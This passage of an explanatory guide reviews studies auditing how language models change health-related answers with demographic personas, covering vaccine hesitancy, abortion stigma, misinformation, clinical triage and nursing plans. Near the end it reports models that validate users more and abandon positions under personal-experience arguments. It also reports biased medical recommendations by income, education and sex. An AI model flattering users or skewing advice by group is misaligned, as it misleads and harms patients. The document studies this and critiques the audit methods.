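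- The smallest difference that the audit could reliably detect, and how large a difference would matter in practice.
- The total number of tests, including those with no significant result, and the correction for them.
- The number of refused and discarded texts in each group, with the reasons.
- The texts themselves, so that other researchers can check the analysis after the model has changed.

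## What models say about health when they speak as a member of a group

A model that imitates different groups should reproduce the real differences between them, so an audit of speaker personas needs to compare the model's texts with answers from real people.

### What real people said about the vaccines

The share of people who were hesitant about a COVID-19 vaccine depends on when researchers asked. *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with the Understanding America Study, a panel meant to represent the US population. About 25% of its respondents were hesitant about a future vaccine in early 2020, more than 40% from July to September, and fewer than 40% at the end of the year. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey with 13 million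 responses from US Facebook users, in which hesitancy started at 45% in January 2021. Wording may explain part of the difference. The panel asked how likely people were to get a vaccine once it was available, while the question that Hou and colleagues took from public health research is about a vaccine offered today.

A persona without a date has no single correct attitude. When a model writes as a man without a degree, the level of trust in its text could be accurate for March 2020 but far too high for August 2020.

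There is less evidence on how groups of real people differ. Khaokaew and colleagues cite earlier research in which vaccine acceptance varied with income and education, and in their panel Black respondents were more hesitant than White or Asian respondents. None of the vaccine studies below compares personas of different religions or cities with real members of those groups, so these studies can't show whether a gap between Hindu and Muslim personas in Rome is too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

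### Vaccine decisions in four periods of 2020

Khaokaew and colleagues gave the panel's question to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Ministral and Galactica. Each persona had an age, gender, income, race, education and level of worry. The prompt also described one of four periods, such as April to June, with its lockdowns and overwhelmed hospitals, or October to December, with the election and first emergency approvals.

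No model followed the real changes over the year. Llama 3 was closest in the first two periods but then underestimated hesitancy. Gemma 2 did well from July to September and Ministral from October to December. Galactica overestimated hesitancy throughout.

To compare groups, the researchers divided the lowest group's rate by the highest group's. A ratio of 1 means that all groups gave the same answers:

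| Attribute | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | Ministral | Galactica |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Race | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Income | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Education | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

The gaps by education and income in Gemma 2 and Ministral are very wide. Gemma 2's ratio of 0.06 for education means that one level of schooling had a rate about 16 times as high as another. This is almost certainly an exaggeration, but the paper gives no ratios for the real respondents, so we can't tell how large it is. Llama 3's ratios for income and education are about 0.6, and it is unclear whether those gaps are exaggerated at all.

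The paper also leaves unclear whether the ratios compare rates of acceptance or refusal. It describes them as ratios of vaccine acceptance, but elsewhere defines acceptance as the percentage who would *not* get vaccinated. The difference matters a lot when few people refuse. If 5% of one group and 10% of another refuse, the ratio is 0.50 for refusals and 0.95 for acceptances, although the gap is 5 points either way.

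Part of the gap may arise because the researchers ran each prompt three times and kept only the majority answer. If a model accepts the vaccine 60% of the time for one persona and 80% for another, the majority answer will be acceptance about 65% of the time for the first and 90% for the second, which widens the gap from 20 points to 25. An auditor measuring how much two groups differ should keep all three answers.

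Khaokaew and colleagues show human results alongside the models' only for race, and the models mostly understated the differences between races. Llama 3's personas had low hesitancy for every race, while Galactica's and Ministral's had nearly the same rate for all. Gemma 2 came closest to the real ranking, with over 70% hesitancy for Black personas, but its differences between races were still smaller than the panel's.

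The same model can therefore exaggerate group differences for one attribute and understate them for another. Galactica's results also show why equal treatment is the wrong standard for judging imitation. The researchers call its predictions the most balanced, but if a model gives nearly identical answers for groups that really differ, the persona is having little effect on its answers.

### Getting the total right

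Hou and colleagues simulated a small society, VacSim, in which 100 personas discuss vaccination. In each simulated week, a persona reads news, a government policy and other personas' posts, writes its own post, and rates its willingness to get vaccinated from 1 to 4. Ratings of 1 and 2 count as hesitant.

Early tests suggested that the models favoured vaccines and were easy to persuade. The researchers responded by instructing them to be stubborn when necessary, and by adjusting their answers. Instead of one rating, each persona gave a probability for every rating, *P*₁ to *P*₄, which the program then changed to

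$$\tilde{P}_i=\frac{P_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{k=1}^{4}P_k^{1/T}}$$

Setting *T* above 1 makes the four probabilities more equal, and setting it below 1 makes them less equal. The researchers tried six settings for each model and kept the one that brought hesitancy closest to the survey's initial 45%. At their best settings, Llama 3.1, Phi and Qwen came within about 0.6 points of that figure, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 were still more than 20 points off.

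With Llama 3.1, the researchers then simulated 35 weeks under several policies. The most accurate run differed from the survey by only 2.82 percentage points on average, but the researchers had already tuned the starting level to the same survey, and they chose this run from several after seeing the real results. The model may also have learned from its training data how the vaccination campaign went.

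The adjustment can distort the estimates for groups while correcting the national total. Suppose a persona with a degree gives four answers with probabilities of 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.45, and one without a degree gives them with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If the first two answers count as hesitant, the personas are hesitant 20% and 70% of the time. Setting *T* to 2 changes these figures to 33% and 61%, which cuts the gap from 50 points to 27. The formula pulls every persona towards 50%, whether or not real people with that background are closer to 50%. A match with the national total is therefore not evidence that the model is right about education, religion or place.

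### Emotions about the vaccines

In *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) compared emotions instead of decisions. GPT-4o mini wrote social media posts as American and Canadian personas, mainly about a court ruling on abortion and a suicide hotline. In a supplementary test about COVID-19 vaccines, the researchers compared the personas' emotions with Facebook users' reactions to links claiming that the vaccines worked or that they caused deaths.

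Women expressed slightly more sadness than men in both sets of data. Younger people reacted more strongly than older people, with more anger and more joy or love. On Facebook, men reacted to pro-vaccine links with somewhat more anger than women did. The personas preserved these differences, but their reactions were less extreme and changed more smoothly from one age group to the next.

Besides gender, each persona's prompt included a political leaning, moral values, personality scores and cues about its likely emotions. A formula produced these cues from the persona's personality and its stance on the event. Differences between left-wing and right-wing personas could repeat what the researchers put in. But the men's and women's personality scores were almost identical, so the extra sadness in the women's posts probably came from the model's response to the gender label.

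The evidence for the match is weak, though. Marigliano and colleagues present the vaccine comparison in a figure and describe it, but report no statistical tests. The measures also differ, since a Facebook user clicks one reaction while a classifier scores each of the model's posts for several emotions. This difference may explain some of the smoothness. And a click on "Angry" under a pro-vaccine link could express anger at the vaccine or at people who refuse it, so similar amounts of anger may have opposite meanings.

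### Abortion stigma, by religion and education

The best comparison by religion and education is about abortion. *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2026) used a 20-item questionnaire that measures four aspects of stigma in women who have had an abortion: worries about other people's judgement, isolation, self-judgement, and condemnation by the community. An earlier study had tested the questionnaire on 627 women at US clinics. Sharma and colleagues created 627 personas with the same proportions of each age, race, religion and level of education, and had five models answer the questionnaire as each persona.

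This design has a major advantage for an audit, because the models answered the same questions as the real women. The researchers could also estimate each attribute's effect in the same way for both, with the other attributes held constant. Here are three of those effects, in points on the questionnaire's scales:

| Source of answers | Condemnation: Catholic vs not religious | Condemnation: very vs somewhat religious | Isolation: high school vs some college |
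|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real women | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.40 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| OSS-20B | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

For religion, every model got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size. GPT-5.4's gap between Catholic and non-religious personas is five times the real gap, on a scale that goes up to 4.

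Real women whose education ended with high school reported less isolation than women with some college, but every model's personas reported more. In four of the models, stigma also fell steadily with each step up in education, on isolation and on most of the other scales. Real women's isolation did not follow this pattern. Compared with women who had some college, it was 0.09 points higher for women who hadn't finished high school, 0.15 lower for those whose education ended with high school, and 0.09 lower for college graduates.

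One possible explanation is that the models apply a general rule that more education means less hardship. A model could learn this rule because it would often be right, but it fails here. An auditor without the human data would probably have found the models' pattern plausible. There was a similar reversal for race. Black women reported fewer worries about judgement than White women, but four of the five models generated significantly more for Black personas.

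Across all attributes and scales, the models' effects had the same direction as the human effects in 321 of 530 comparisons, or 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is somewhat unfair to the models, because only 23 of the 110 human effects were statistically significant, and the direction of the others may be due to chance. The real women also came from a single study of clinic patients, so other women might answer differently.

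The prompt had told each model to answer as a "thoughtful, emotionally aware woman", which might have affected the results. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the main comparisons of race, education and age with a neutral instruction and pairs of personas that differed in only one attribute. The education pattern for isolation kept its direction in all five models except GPT-5.4-mini. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of having only a high-school education more than doubled, from 0.35 to 0.82. The wording seems to influence the size of an effect more than its direction, so auditors should be especially careful when they describe one group's difference as several times as large as another's.

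The models' answers to some questions hardly varied. When asked whether they had withheld information about their abortion from someone close to them, 36% of the real women answered "Never", but none of the models' approximately 9,400 responses did. OSS-20B chose "Once" 98% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B chose "More than once" 97% of the time.

The low temperature of 0.1 doesn't explain why 627 different personas would agree. The models' stigma scores varied by religion and education, but their answers treated nearly every woman as having kept a secret.

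### Exaggerated between groups, flattened within them

These two errors can occur together, and the average can still be perfect. Suppose five people without a degree and five with one rate their willingness to get a vaccine from 1 to 5, and a model then answers as each of them (the numbers are invented):

| | No degree | Mean | Degree | Mean | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Real people | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
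| Model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.2 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.4 | 3.3 |

The model exaggerates the difference between the groups, giving 2.2 points instead of 0.6. It also reduces the variation within them, with no enthusiastic answers from people without a degree and no doubtful ones from graduates. In a random pair of one graduate and one non-graduate, the graduate is more willing 62% of the time among real people, counting ties as half, and 100% of the time in the model's answers.

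Flattening also makes effect sizes misleading. The real difference of 0.6 points is about half a standard deviation. If the model had matched the real means but kept its narrow range of answers, the same difference would be 1.3 standard deviations. An auditor who reports only the effect size could mistake a lack of variety for a strong response to education. It is safer to report the difference in points and the spread within each group separately.

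Models tend to commit to one answer, which could be one reason why they exaggerate some gaps between groups and flatten others. The 70-billion-parameter Llama that Lutz and colleagues tested, for example, usually gave one survey option nearly all the probability. Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another would accept a vaccine. A model that always gives the majority view would show 0% acceptance in the first group and 100% in the second. If the real figures were 60% and 80%, it would show 100% in both, erasing the difference between them.

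### Belief in health misinformation

*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) measured how predictable simulated people are. In one of its three surveys, 486 American adults rated five false health claims and said whether they would share them. One claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. Several models then answered as each respondent, using a profile that included the person's demographics, attitudes such as trust in science, and the people they talked to.

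All of this information together explained only 7% of the variation in belief among real people, but 69% to 83% in the simulated answers, depending on the prompt format. The correlation between belief and willingness to share was also higher in the simulation, at about 0.9 instead of 0.61. Real people sometimes share claims they don't believe, for instance as entertainment, but the simulated people rarely did.

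The contrast is probably real, but the figures overstate it. Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers for each respondent before calculating the figures, which removes much of the random variation. If a profile explained 10% of the variation in each of ten models' answers, and the rest were independent noise, it would explain 53% of the variation in their average. A fair comparison would match one person's answer with one answer from one model.

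Leaving out information about people's social contacts made predictions of belief and sharing worse in the real data but made almost no difference in the simulated data. Averaging doesn't explain this difference as easily. The models relied on attitudes, especially trust in science and political leaning, which they also mentioned most often when explaining their answers. The researchers suggest that people writing about misinformation discuss these attitudes far more than they discuss who talks to whom. If so, models may give too much weight to whatever people commonly write about a group.

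The 7% also shows that a persona's description should determine little of what a model says. People with similar backgrounds believe different things, so a model that imitated these respondents well would give a wide range of answers for any profile.

In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models predict whether particular Americans would judge a headline or rumour to be true. The claims were mostly general news, with science and health as one theme. Predictions were less accurate when the prompt gave only a person's gender, age, education or type of area than when it gave no personal information.

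Models predicted people's answers more accurately when they were also given the demographic group's most common responses to World Values Survey questions. For one set of rumours, average accuracy rose from 56.8% with no information to 65.6% with the demographic label and the group's beliefs. For a set of headlines, it rose from 88.9% to 90.9%. The headlines left less room for improvement, probably because a model can predict many of the answers just by recognising which headlines are true.

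The researchers then chose claims that different groups had judged alike, so knowing a person's group did not help predict their answer. The models still changed some predictions when the label changed, most often for education (finishing high school or not) and for rural or urban residence. Any consistent difference between the groups on those claims came from the model rather than the human data. Mistral and Qwen changed their predictions less than Llama and DeepSeek did.

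### Two early results

Two earlier studies of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, had already found much of this. Haupt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Role-Playing Prompts on ChatGPT's Misinformation Detection Accuracy*, had the model judge 36 real tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, masks and the drug hydroxychloroquine, 12 of which contained misinformation. Each of the 48 personas combined politics, education, rural or urban residence, religiosity and a narcissistic or empathetic personality. The model judged every tweet 30 times as each persona.

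Without a persona, the model recognised 68.1% of the misinformation. With a full persona, it recognised 29.3%. Which persona it was made much less difference:

| Persona | Misinformation recognised |
|---|---:|
| High school | 29.2% |
| Undergraduate degree | 30.5% |
| Graduate degree | 28.1% |
| Rural | 29.5% |
| Urban | 29.0% |
| Religious | 25.6% |
| Atheist | 33.0% |

The 7-point gap by religiosity is the largest of these, but it comes from only 12 tweets. The model recognised some of them almost always and others almost never, so a different 12 might have given another result. The study also had no human results by religion or education, so it can't show whether 7 points is too much.

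In earlier research, paid online workers recognised 65.1% of the misinformation in the same tweets, and students recognised 77.7%. The model with a graduate persona recognised 28%, which is unrealistic for a graduate. Without a persona, the model called the tweet "Btw hydroxychloroquine cures Covid" misinformation in 93% of runs. This fell to 28% with a full persona and to zero when the persona had only a political identity, whether liberal or conservative.

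The instructions may have caused much of the drop. Prompts with a persona told the model to align its reasoning with the identity, and it could have treated this as a request to disagree with the official view. That would explain why the results were so similar across very different identities. An auditor who compared only one persona with no persona would have found the same huge effect whether the persona was religious or atheist.

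Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse, but Divisive*, asked GPT-3.5 to answer as a man or as a woman and rate how likely a claim was to harm some demographic groups more than others. They compared its ratings with those of American workers on 160 claims, including some about health and science. The model's ratings reflected real gender differences but exaggerated them, even on topics where men and women largely agreed.

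The 1,592 human ratings in that comparison came from 27 people, and only 30 of the ratings were women's judgements of health and science claims. Those 30 may come from just a few women, whose opinions could easily differ from those of women in general. The finding fits the later evidence on religion in the abortion study, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much GPT-3.5 exaggerated gender gaps on health.

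### Do these personas represent anyone?

Researchers disagree about what such results imply for simulation. Marigliano and colleagues think personas can't replace people but can help researchers model collective behaviour and test hypotheses that would be difficult or unethical to test on real people. Choi and colleagues think simulated surveys are more useful for finding where models differ from human judgement than for replacing human answers.

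Some evidence suggests that naming a group in a prompt doesn't make a model more representative of that group. Neumann, Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted how different groups would judge politeness and offensiveness. Naming the group often made the predictions less accurate, particularly for Asian and Black people. The judgements weren't about health and the models are old, but Borah and colleagues got a similar result when they used demographic prompts with other models.

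Another objection would apply even if the predictions were accurate. Agnew and colleagues, whom the gender study also cites, argue that capturing participants' diverse views with a model is "illusory", because nobody from the group takes part. If a health agency asks simulated Muslims about its vaccine leaflet, real Muslims have no chance to raise a concern that the agency didn't anticipate. This is a strong objection to replacing a consultation with a simulation, but a much weaker one to a study that only examines what a model writes.

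An auditor can use that distinction as a defence. The audit tests the model, and the persona is a way to provoke a response from it. If the word "Catholic" makes GPT-5.4 write about condemnation, that is a fact about GPT-5.4, whatever real Catholics experience. The same defence applies to CDS, which doesn't present its texts as human opinion. The texts may also matter in their own right, because people can publish them, read them in a role-playing app or use them to train another model.

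This defence works for claims about sensitivity, as long as the auditor describes the result as the effect of a label in a particular prompt. It also works for medical errors, because an auditor doesn't need a survey of atheists to show that hydroxychloroquine doesn't cure COVID-19, or to count how often a model's answers in an atheist's voice support the claim that it does.

An auditor needs human data to call a difference a stereotype, an exaggeration or an erasure, because each of those words compares the model with real people. In the abortion study, for example, the models' answers on religion and on education look equally plausible by themselves, and only the human data show that one pattern is too strong and the other runs the wrong way. Realistic personas also matter if the auditor wants to predict how a model will behave in practice. A narcissistic, rural, atheist graduate may produce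 an interesting response, but few users would ask for that persona.

A fair comparison needs real people from both groups who answered the same question at about the same time, and enough of them. Suppose a model's texts for graduates favour the vaccine 30 points more often than those for non-graduates, with a standard error of 2 points, and a survey finds a gap of 20 points with a standard error of 5. The model's gap seems to be 10 points too large, but the standard error of that difference is

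$$\sqrt{2^2+5^2}\approx 5.4$$

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.6 to 20.6 points, which includes zero, or no exaggeration. Generating thousands more texts would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the survey. With four times as many respondents, the interval would be about 3.7 to 16.3 points, and the auditor could conclude that the model exaggerates.

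## What models tell people, and say about patients, of different groups

When the person in the prompt is a user or a patient, an auditor can often judge the output without survey data, because clinical guidelines specify what advice the person should get. The auditor checks whether the advice changes across groups, by how much, and whether there is a medical reason for the change.

### HPV vaccine advice for women and men

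HPV is a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and other cancers, and the vaccine works best before a person's first exposure. Omnicuris, a medical education site, summarises an audit of the advice GPT-4o gave about this vaccine on 1 and 2 May 2025. The auditors wrote one question about eligibility and 12 based on misconceptions, and asked each one for both sexes in six age bands. This gave 156 prompts, which they reworded to get 720. Two annotators classified the vaccine recommendation in each reply.

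| Age | Type of reply | Women | Men |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 26 | Recommends the vaccine | 100% | 100% |
| 27 to 45 | Strongly endorses it | 14.0% | 68.7% |
| Over 45 | Recommends against it | 59.9% | 41.1% |

The figures for people over 26 are estimates from a statistical model, and those for the oldest group are much less certain.

The differences by age have a good clinical reason. Most national guidelines recommend the vaccine routinely up to age 26, and from 27 to 45 they leave the decision to the patient and doctor together. They don't distinguish between men and women in that older group, so the gap of 55 percentage points between the sexes has no such justification.

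The men's replies may be worse than the women's, although Omnicuris interprets the gap as hesitancy towards women. If the guidelines call for a shared decision, the strong endorsements given to two thirds of the men go further than the guidelines do. The women's replies could be closer to the guidelines, but that depends on how many of the 86% without a strong endorsement suggested a shared decision and how many were just vague, which Omnicuris doesn't report.

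The size of the gap is also uncertain. Each age band has only 13 questions per sex, and reworded versions of them don't count as new questions. Omnicuris refers to both "users" and "profiles", so the person in the prompt may have been the user or someone the user was asking about. The audit covered only one model, now several generations old, and didn't vary religion, education or city.

In *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information*, Laily, Schwab-Reese and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT and Claude personalised their answers for young adults, while DeepSeek and the health chatbot Docus did not.

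### Side effects, by education and religion

*Robust or Suggestible?* varies education and religion, though it covers drugs instead of vaccines. The researchers took 1,000 reports about cancer patients from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of side effects. They tested GPT-4o and Bio-Medical-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted to medical text. Each prompt included the patient's age, sex, weight, disease and drug, along with one of 25 social labels, and asked whether the side effect in the report would happen. They also told the model to act as a general practitioner, a specialist or a patient.

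The prompt doesn't say whom the label describes, but the models' explanations treat it as the patient's. These are the shares of "yes" answers, averaged over the three roles:

| Label | GPT-4o | Bio-Medical-Llama |
|---|---:|---:|
| Less than high school | 60.6% | 75.3% |
| High school graduate | 60.7% | 59.6% |
| College graduate | 55.3% | 51.8% |
| Postgraduate degree | 50.4% | 44.5% |
| Jewish | 74.0% | 62.0% |
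| Christian | 73.2% | 60.7% |
| Atheist | 75.3% | 57.1% |
| Religious | 55.6% | 56.9% |

These shares measure how often a model predicts a side effect. The paper calls them accuracy because every side effect in the data really occurred, but this means a model that always answered "yes" would be 100% accurate. Both models predicted side effects more often for patients with little schooling. The gap between the lowest and highest levels of education is 10 percentage points in GPT-4o and 31 in Bio-Medical-Llama.

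The results for religion look more like an effect of wording. GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers for Jewish, Christian and atheist patients, but answered "yes" about 18 points less often when the label was "Religious". Christians are religious too, so a general association between religion and side effects can't explain the difference. GPT-4o mentioned the label in about half of its explanations for "Religious" patients and in less than a fifth of those for Christians.

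The prompt also pushed the models to change their answers. It included the answer without a persona, "Yes", and an instruction to re-evaluate "strictly based on the updated context", which could easily read as a request to find some way in which the label matters. All labels came with the same instruction, so comparing them is still informative, but the gaps might be much smaller in an ordinary medical question.

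Education could conceivably affect the risk of an overdose if, as GPT-4o suggested, college graduates follow medication instructions better. But that can't explain why a high-school graduate would be more likely to lose their hair during chemotherapy, which is another of the reasons the models gave.

### Emergency patients with and without a label

The largest audit of patient descriptions began with 500 emergency cases. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) gave nine models each case without a social label and then with each of 23 labels for race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income or housing. The models decided how urgent the case was, which tests the patient needed, where to treat them, and whether they needed a mental health assessment. The published study used 1,000 cases in 32 versions and collected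 over 1.7 million outputs, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement by Mount Sinai, the New York health system where the study was done. Half of those cases were real and half synthetic, according to the technology news site TechTarget.

Mental health assessments changed most. In the first version, GPT-4o recommended them far more often for homeless patients than for the same patients without a label. The preprint reports an increase of 73.3% but also gives a figure of 0.840, apparently the difference in scores, and doesn't explain how the two figures are related. For transgender men, the reported increase was 40.6%.

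Other decisions changed much less. One large Qwen model scored high-income patients 7.4% higher for further testing, and Llama 3.1 70B scored Black patients 2.7% higher for urgency. The urgency results for single models are weak evidence. With nine models and 23 labels, about ten of the 207 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and only two models showed any significant difference.

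The published study also compared the models with a physician baseline. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports the same overall pattern, with more mental health referrals for some marginalised groups and more advanced imaging for high-income patients.

Income is not a clinical reason to order a scan. It might predict whether the patient can pay for one, but that should not change the answer when a doctor asks what the patient needs. Homelessness is a harder case, because mental illness is more common among homeless people and a doctor might reasonably ask about it. But the models had to decide whether a mental health assessment was indicated for a particular patient, and the group's higher rate of mental illness is a poor reason to order one if nothing in the case suggests a psychiatric problem.

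A mental health referral can also do harm if it implies that a physical complaint is psychological. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), ten models assessed 100 patients with digestive symptoms. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients without a label, and 1.48 times as high for unemployed patients. If the models referred 20% of unlabelled patients, they would refer about 27% of low-income patients.

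### Education matters less often, but not always less

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They varied patients' sex, ethnicity, education (primary school or university), income and health insurance, with two values for each, and tested all 32 combinations. The models listed the ten most likely diagnoses for 19 cases, with 25 runs for each combination. In a separate task, the models rated statements about patients' honesty, relationships and treatment needs.

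The table shows how often changing one attribute made a significant difference:

| Attribute | Main diagnosis moved in the list (19 cases) | Any expert diagnosis moved (121 diagnoses) | Rating changed (22 statements) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex | 8 | 37 | 7 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 34 | 4 |
| Income | 5 | 28 | 6 |
| Education | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| Insurance | 2 | 17 | 7 |

Education had an effect less than half as often as sex did. Most of the shifts were small. Even the diagnoses that moved significantly moved by less than half a place in the ranking on average. The shifts also had no consistent direction. In one case with chest symptoms, the models ranked acid reflux lower for men than for women, but ranked a blood clot in the lung higher.

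But the largest gap in the study came from education. In a case of anxiety or panic attack, Qwen put the correct diagnosis among its top three 98.3% of the time for patients with primary schooling and 30.8% of the time for university graduates. Averaged over all three models, the figures were 53.3% and 31.8%, which leaves an average of about 31% and 32% for the other two models, so the whole gap came from Qwen. An auditor who saw only the count of three cases in 19, or only the average over models, would have badly underestimated Qwen's gap.

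Sex can be a valid reason to rank diagnoses differently, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that experts' lists of diagnoses may vary with a patient's demographics. But even if panic attacks were somewhat less common among graduates, that could hardly justify missing the diagnosis in two thirds of them when the symptoms are the same.

The models were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to suggest sending uninsured patients to another facility. Income made a difference of only 0.8 points. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from a health system in which hospitals avoid patients who may not pay.

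In another test, the models invented patients for medical students and chose the demographics themselves. Qwen gave 92.4% of its hepatitis B patients a high level of education, compared with 22.2% in national data. Ernie erred in the opposite direction for high blood pressure, giving 90.9% of its patients little education, compared with 79.5% in reality.

### Nursing plans for an angry patient

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans, 100 for each of 96 patient profiles. The profiles varied in sex, age, education, income, and urban or rural residence. All the plans were for the same situation, in which a nurse fails to get a needle into a heart patient's vein and the patient becomes upset and insults the nurse.

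Two researchers recorded which of eight themes each plan contained. I convert their relative risks into approximate percentages here:

| Theme | Comparison | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Family support | Less than a bachelor's degree vs degree | 76% | 69% |
| Family support | Rural vs urban | 80% | 65% |
| Safety management | Women vs men | 85% | 94% |
| Nurse training | Rural vs urban | 34% | 44% |

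The last row is the hardest to justify. A nurse's need for more training after a failed attempt doesn't depend on where the patient lives. Family support is easier to justify for a patient who depends on relatives, but the profile doesn't describe the rural patient that way. If "safety management" includes protecting staff, the model may have treated an angry man as more of a threat than an angry woman.

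Experienced nurses then rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. Education made no significant difference to their ratings of safety, completeness or applicability. Plans for urban patients scored 0.22 points higher for completeness than plans for rural patients, and plans for men scored 0.34 points higher for safety than plans for women. The safety gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. Some of it could come from nurses rating plans for men and women differently, if they could tell the patient's sex from the plan.

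All 9,600 plans address the same incident, so the precise percentages are weak evidence about nursing in general. Plans for managing diabetes might differ more by residence, or not at all.

### Place, and the country a model comes from

None of these patient audits compares named cities. The closest evidence is about urban and rural children and comes from *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study asked seven recent models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two 10-year-olds had a higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one attribute, and the prompt said everything else was equal.

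The models chose the child from the low-income household in 40 of 42 decisions. The Western models tended to choose the rural child and the Chinese models the urban one, although all the prompts were in English. The prompts didn't name a country, and the direction of the real difference between rural and urban children varies by country. Each group of models may therefore have answered in a way that fits the country where its developer is based.

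The researchers also repeated the questions after giving both children the same risk factor, such as little sleep. This changed the choice between the urban and rural child 52.4% of the time. A shared risk gives little reason to switch from one child to the other, so these answers seem unstable as well as different between models.

A question that names both groups makes the model more likely to pick one. A parent who asks about their own child doesn't name both groups, and the model might never mention where the family lives.

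### Do labels in a test predict what people get?

The labels these audits give patients are fairly realistic, because medical records usually contain age, sex and address, and a doctor may paste these into a prompt along with the symptoms. But records also contain test results and earlier diagnoses, so the model has less room to guess from a label than it does with a short invented case.

The labels are much less realistic for users, and Tonneau and colleagues showed that the direction of a gap can depend on how the model gets information about the user. A large gap with a label therefore shows how a model can respond when it is given the attribute. To predict the responses users get, an auditor also needs to know how often the model receives that information and in what form.

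### The task decides what an audit finds

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gave models three tasks with similar personas. The first was a multiple-choice quiz of 1,800 questions on 18 subjects, including medicine. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only five were significant, and two remained so after a correction for multiple tests.

In the second task, the user gave an answer to a quiz question and asked whether it was correct. Wherever there was a significant difference between the sexes, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, including wrong ones. In the third task, the user asked what salary to request in a job interview. Of 400 comparisons, 111 showed significant differences, and the model generally suggested lower salaries to women than to men. A persona combining the attributes with the highest suggestions, a "male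 Asian expatriate", got significantly higher figures than one combining those with the lowest, a "female Hispanic refugee", in 35 of 40 comparisons.

An auditor who used only the quiz would have concluded that the personas hardly mattered. But the quiz and the salary question differed in more than the task. The quiz used a speaker persona ("You are a female"), while the salary question used an audience persona ("I am a female"). A salary can also shift by a few thousand dollars, whereas a quiz answer changes only if the model picks another letter. Finally, the researchers repeated each salary question 30 times but asked each quiz question once, which made small differences in salary easier to detect.

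A vaccine audit could separate these explanations by keeping the user the same and varying only the question:

- Do COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility?
- I think COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility. Am I right?
- I want to have a baby next year. Should I get the vaccine first?

The first tests knowledge, the second tests whether the model corrects the user, and the third tests advice. A model could answer the first correctly for everyone and still correct users in one group less often or give them weaker advice.

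### What personal details do to agreement

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, studied whether a model becomes more agreeable when it knows who the user is. They created 500 user profiles with random ages, genders, levels of education, incomes and personalities. Nine models answered the same questions with and without a profile, and GPT-4o mini compared the two replies. The table shows how often it rated the reply with the profile higher, averaged over the models, so 50% means no effect:

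| Task | Emotional validation | Hedging | Accepting the user's view |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% |
| Judging a user who was at fault | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% |
| Debate | not measured | not measured | 70.4% |

With a profile, the models became warmer and hedged more on average, although the increase in validation was significant in only six or seven of the nine models, depending on the task. The effect on beliefs depended on the model's role. A model with a profile was more likely to challenge how the user described the problem when it was giving advice, but more open to the user's position when it was the user's opponent in a debate.

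In at least one model, Qwen3 235B, demographic information alone was enough to make replies more open when the user disagreed with the model in a debate. With a profile containing only demographics, the reply was more open in 83.5% of comparisons, compared with 50.0% for neutral text of no personal relevance. This result runs against the claim in the paper's abstract that demographic information alone is not the cause.

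In longer debates of ten rounds with the same Qwen model, by contrast, a profile alone didn't significantly increase how often the model abandoned its position. When the opponent also argued from personal experience, the model's odds of giving in were about 2.4 times as high as with generic arguments. This suggests that, in a conversation about vaccines, a user saying "I'm a mother of three and I've seen what these vaccines do" may influence the model more than a stored note that she has three children.

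The profiles were random, and the published comparisons don't break the results down by group. They show that giving a model the user's profile changes its reply, but not whether the reply changes more for women or for people without a degree.

### Memory as a persona prompt

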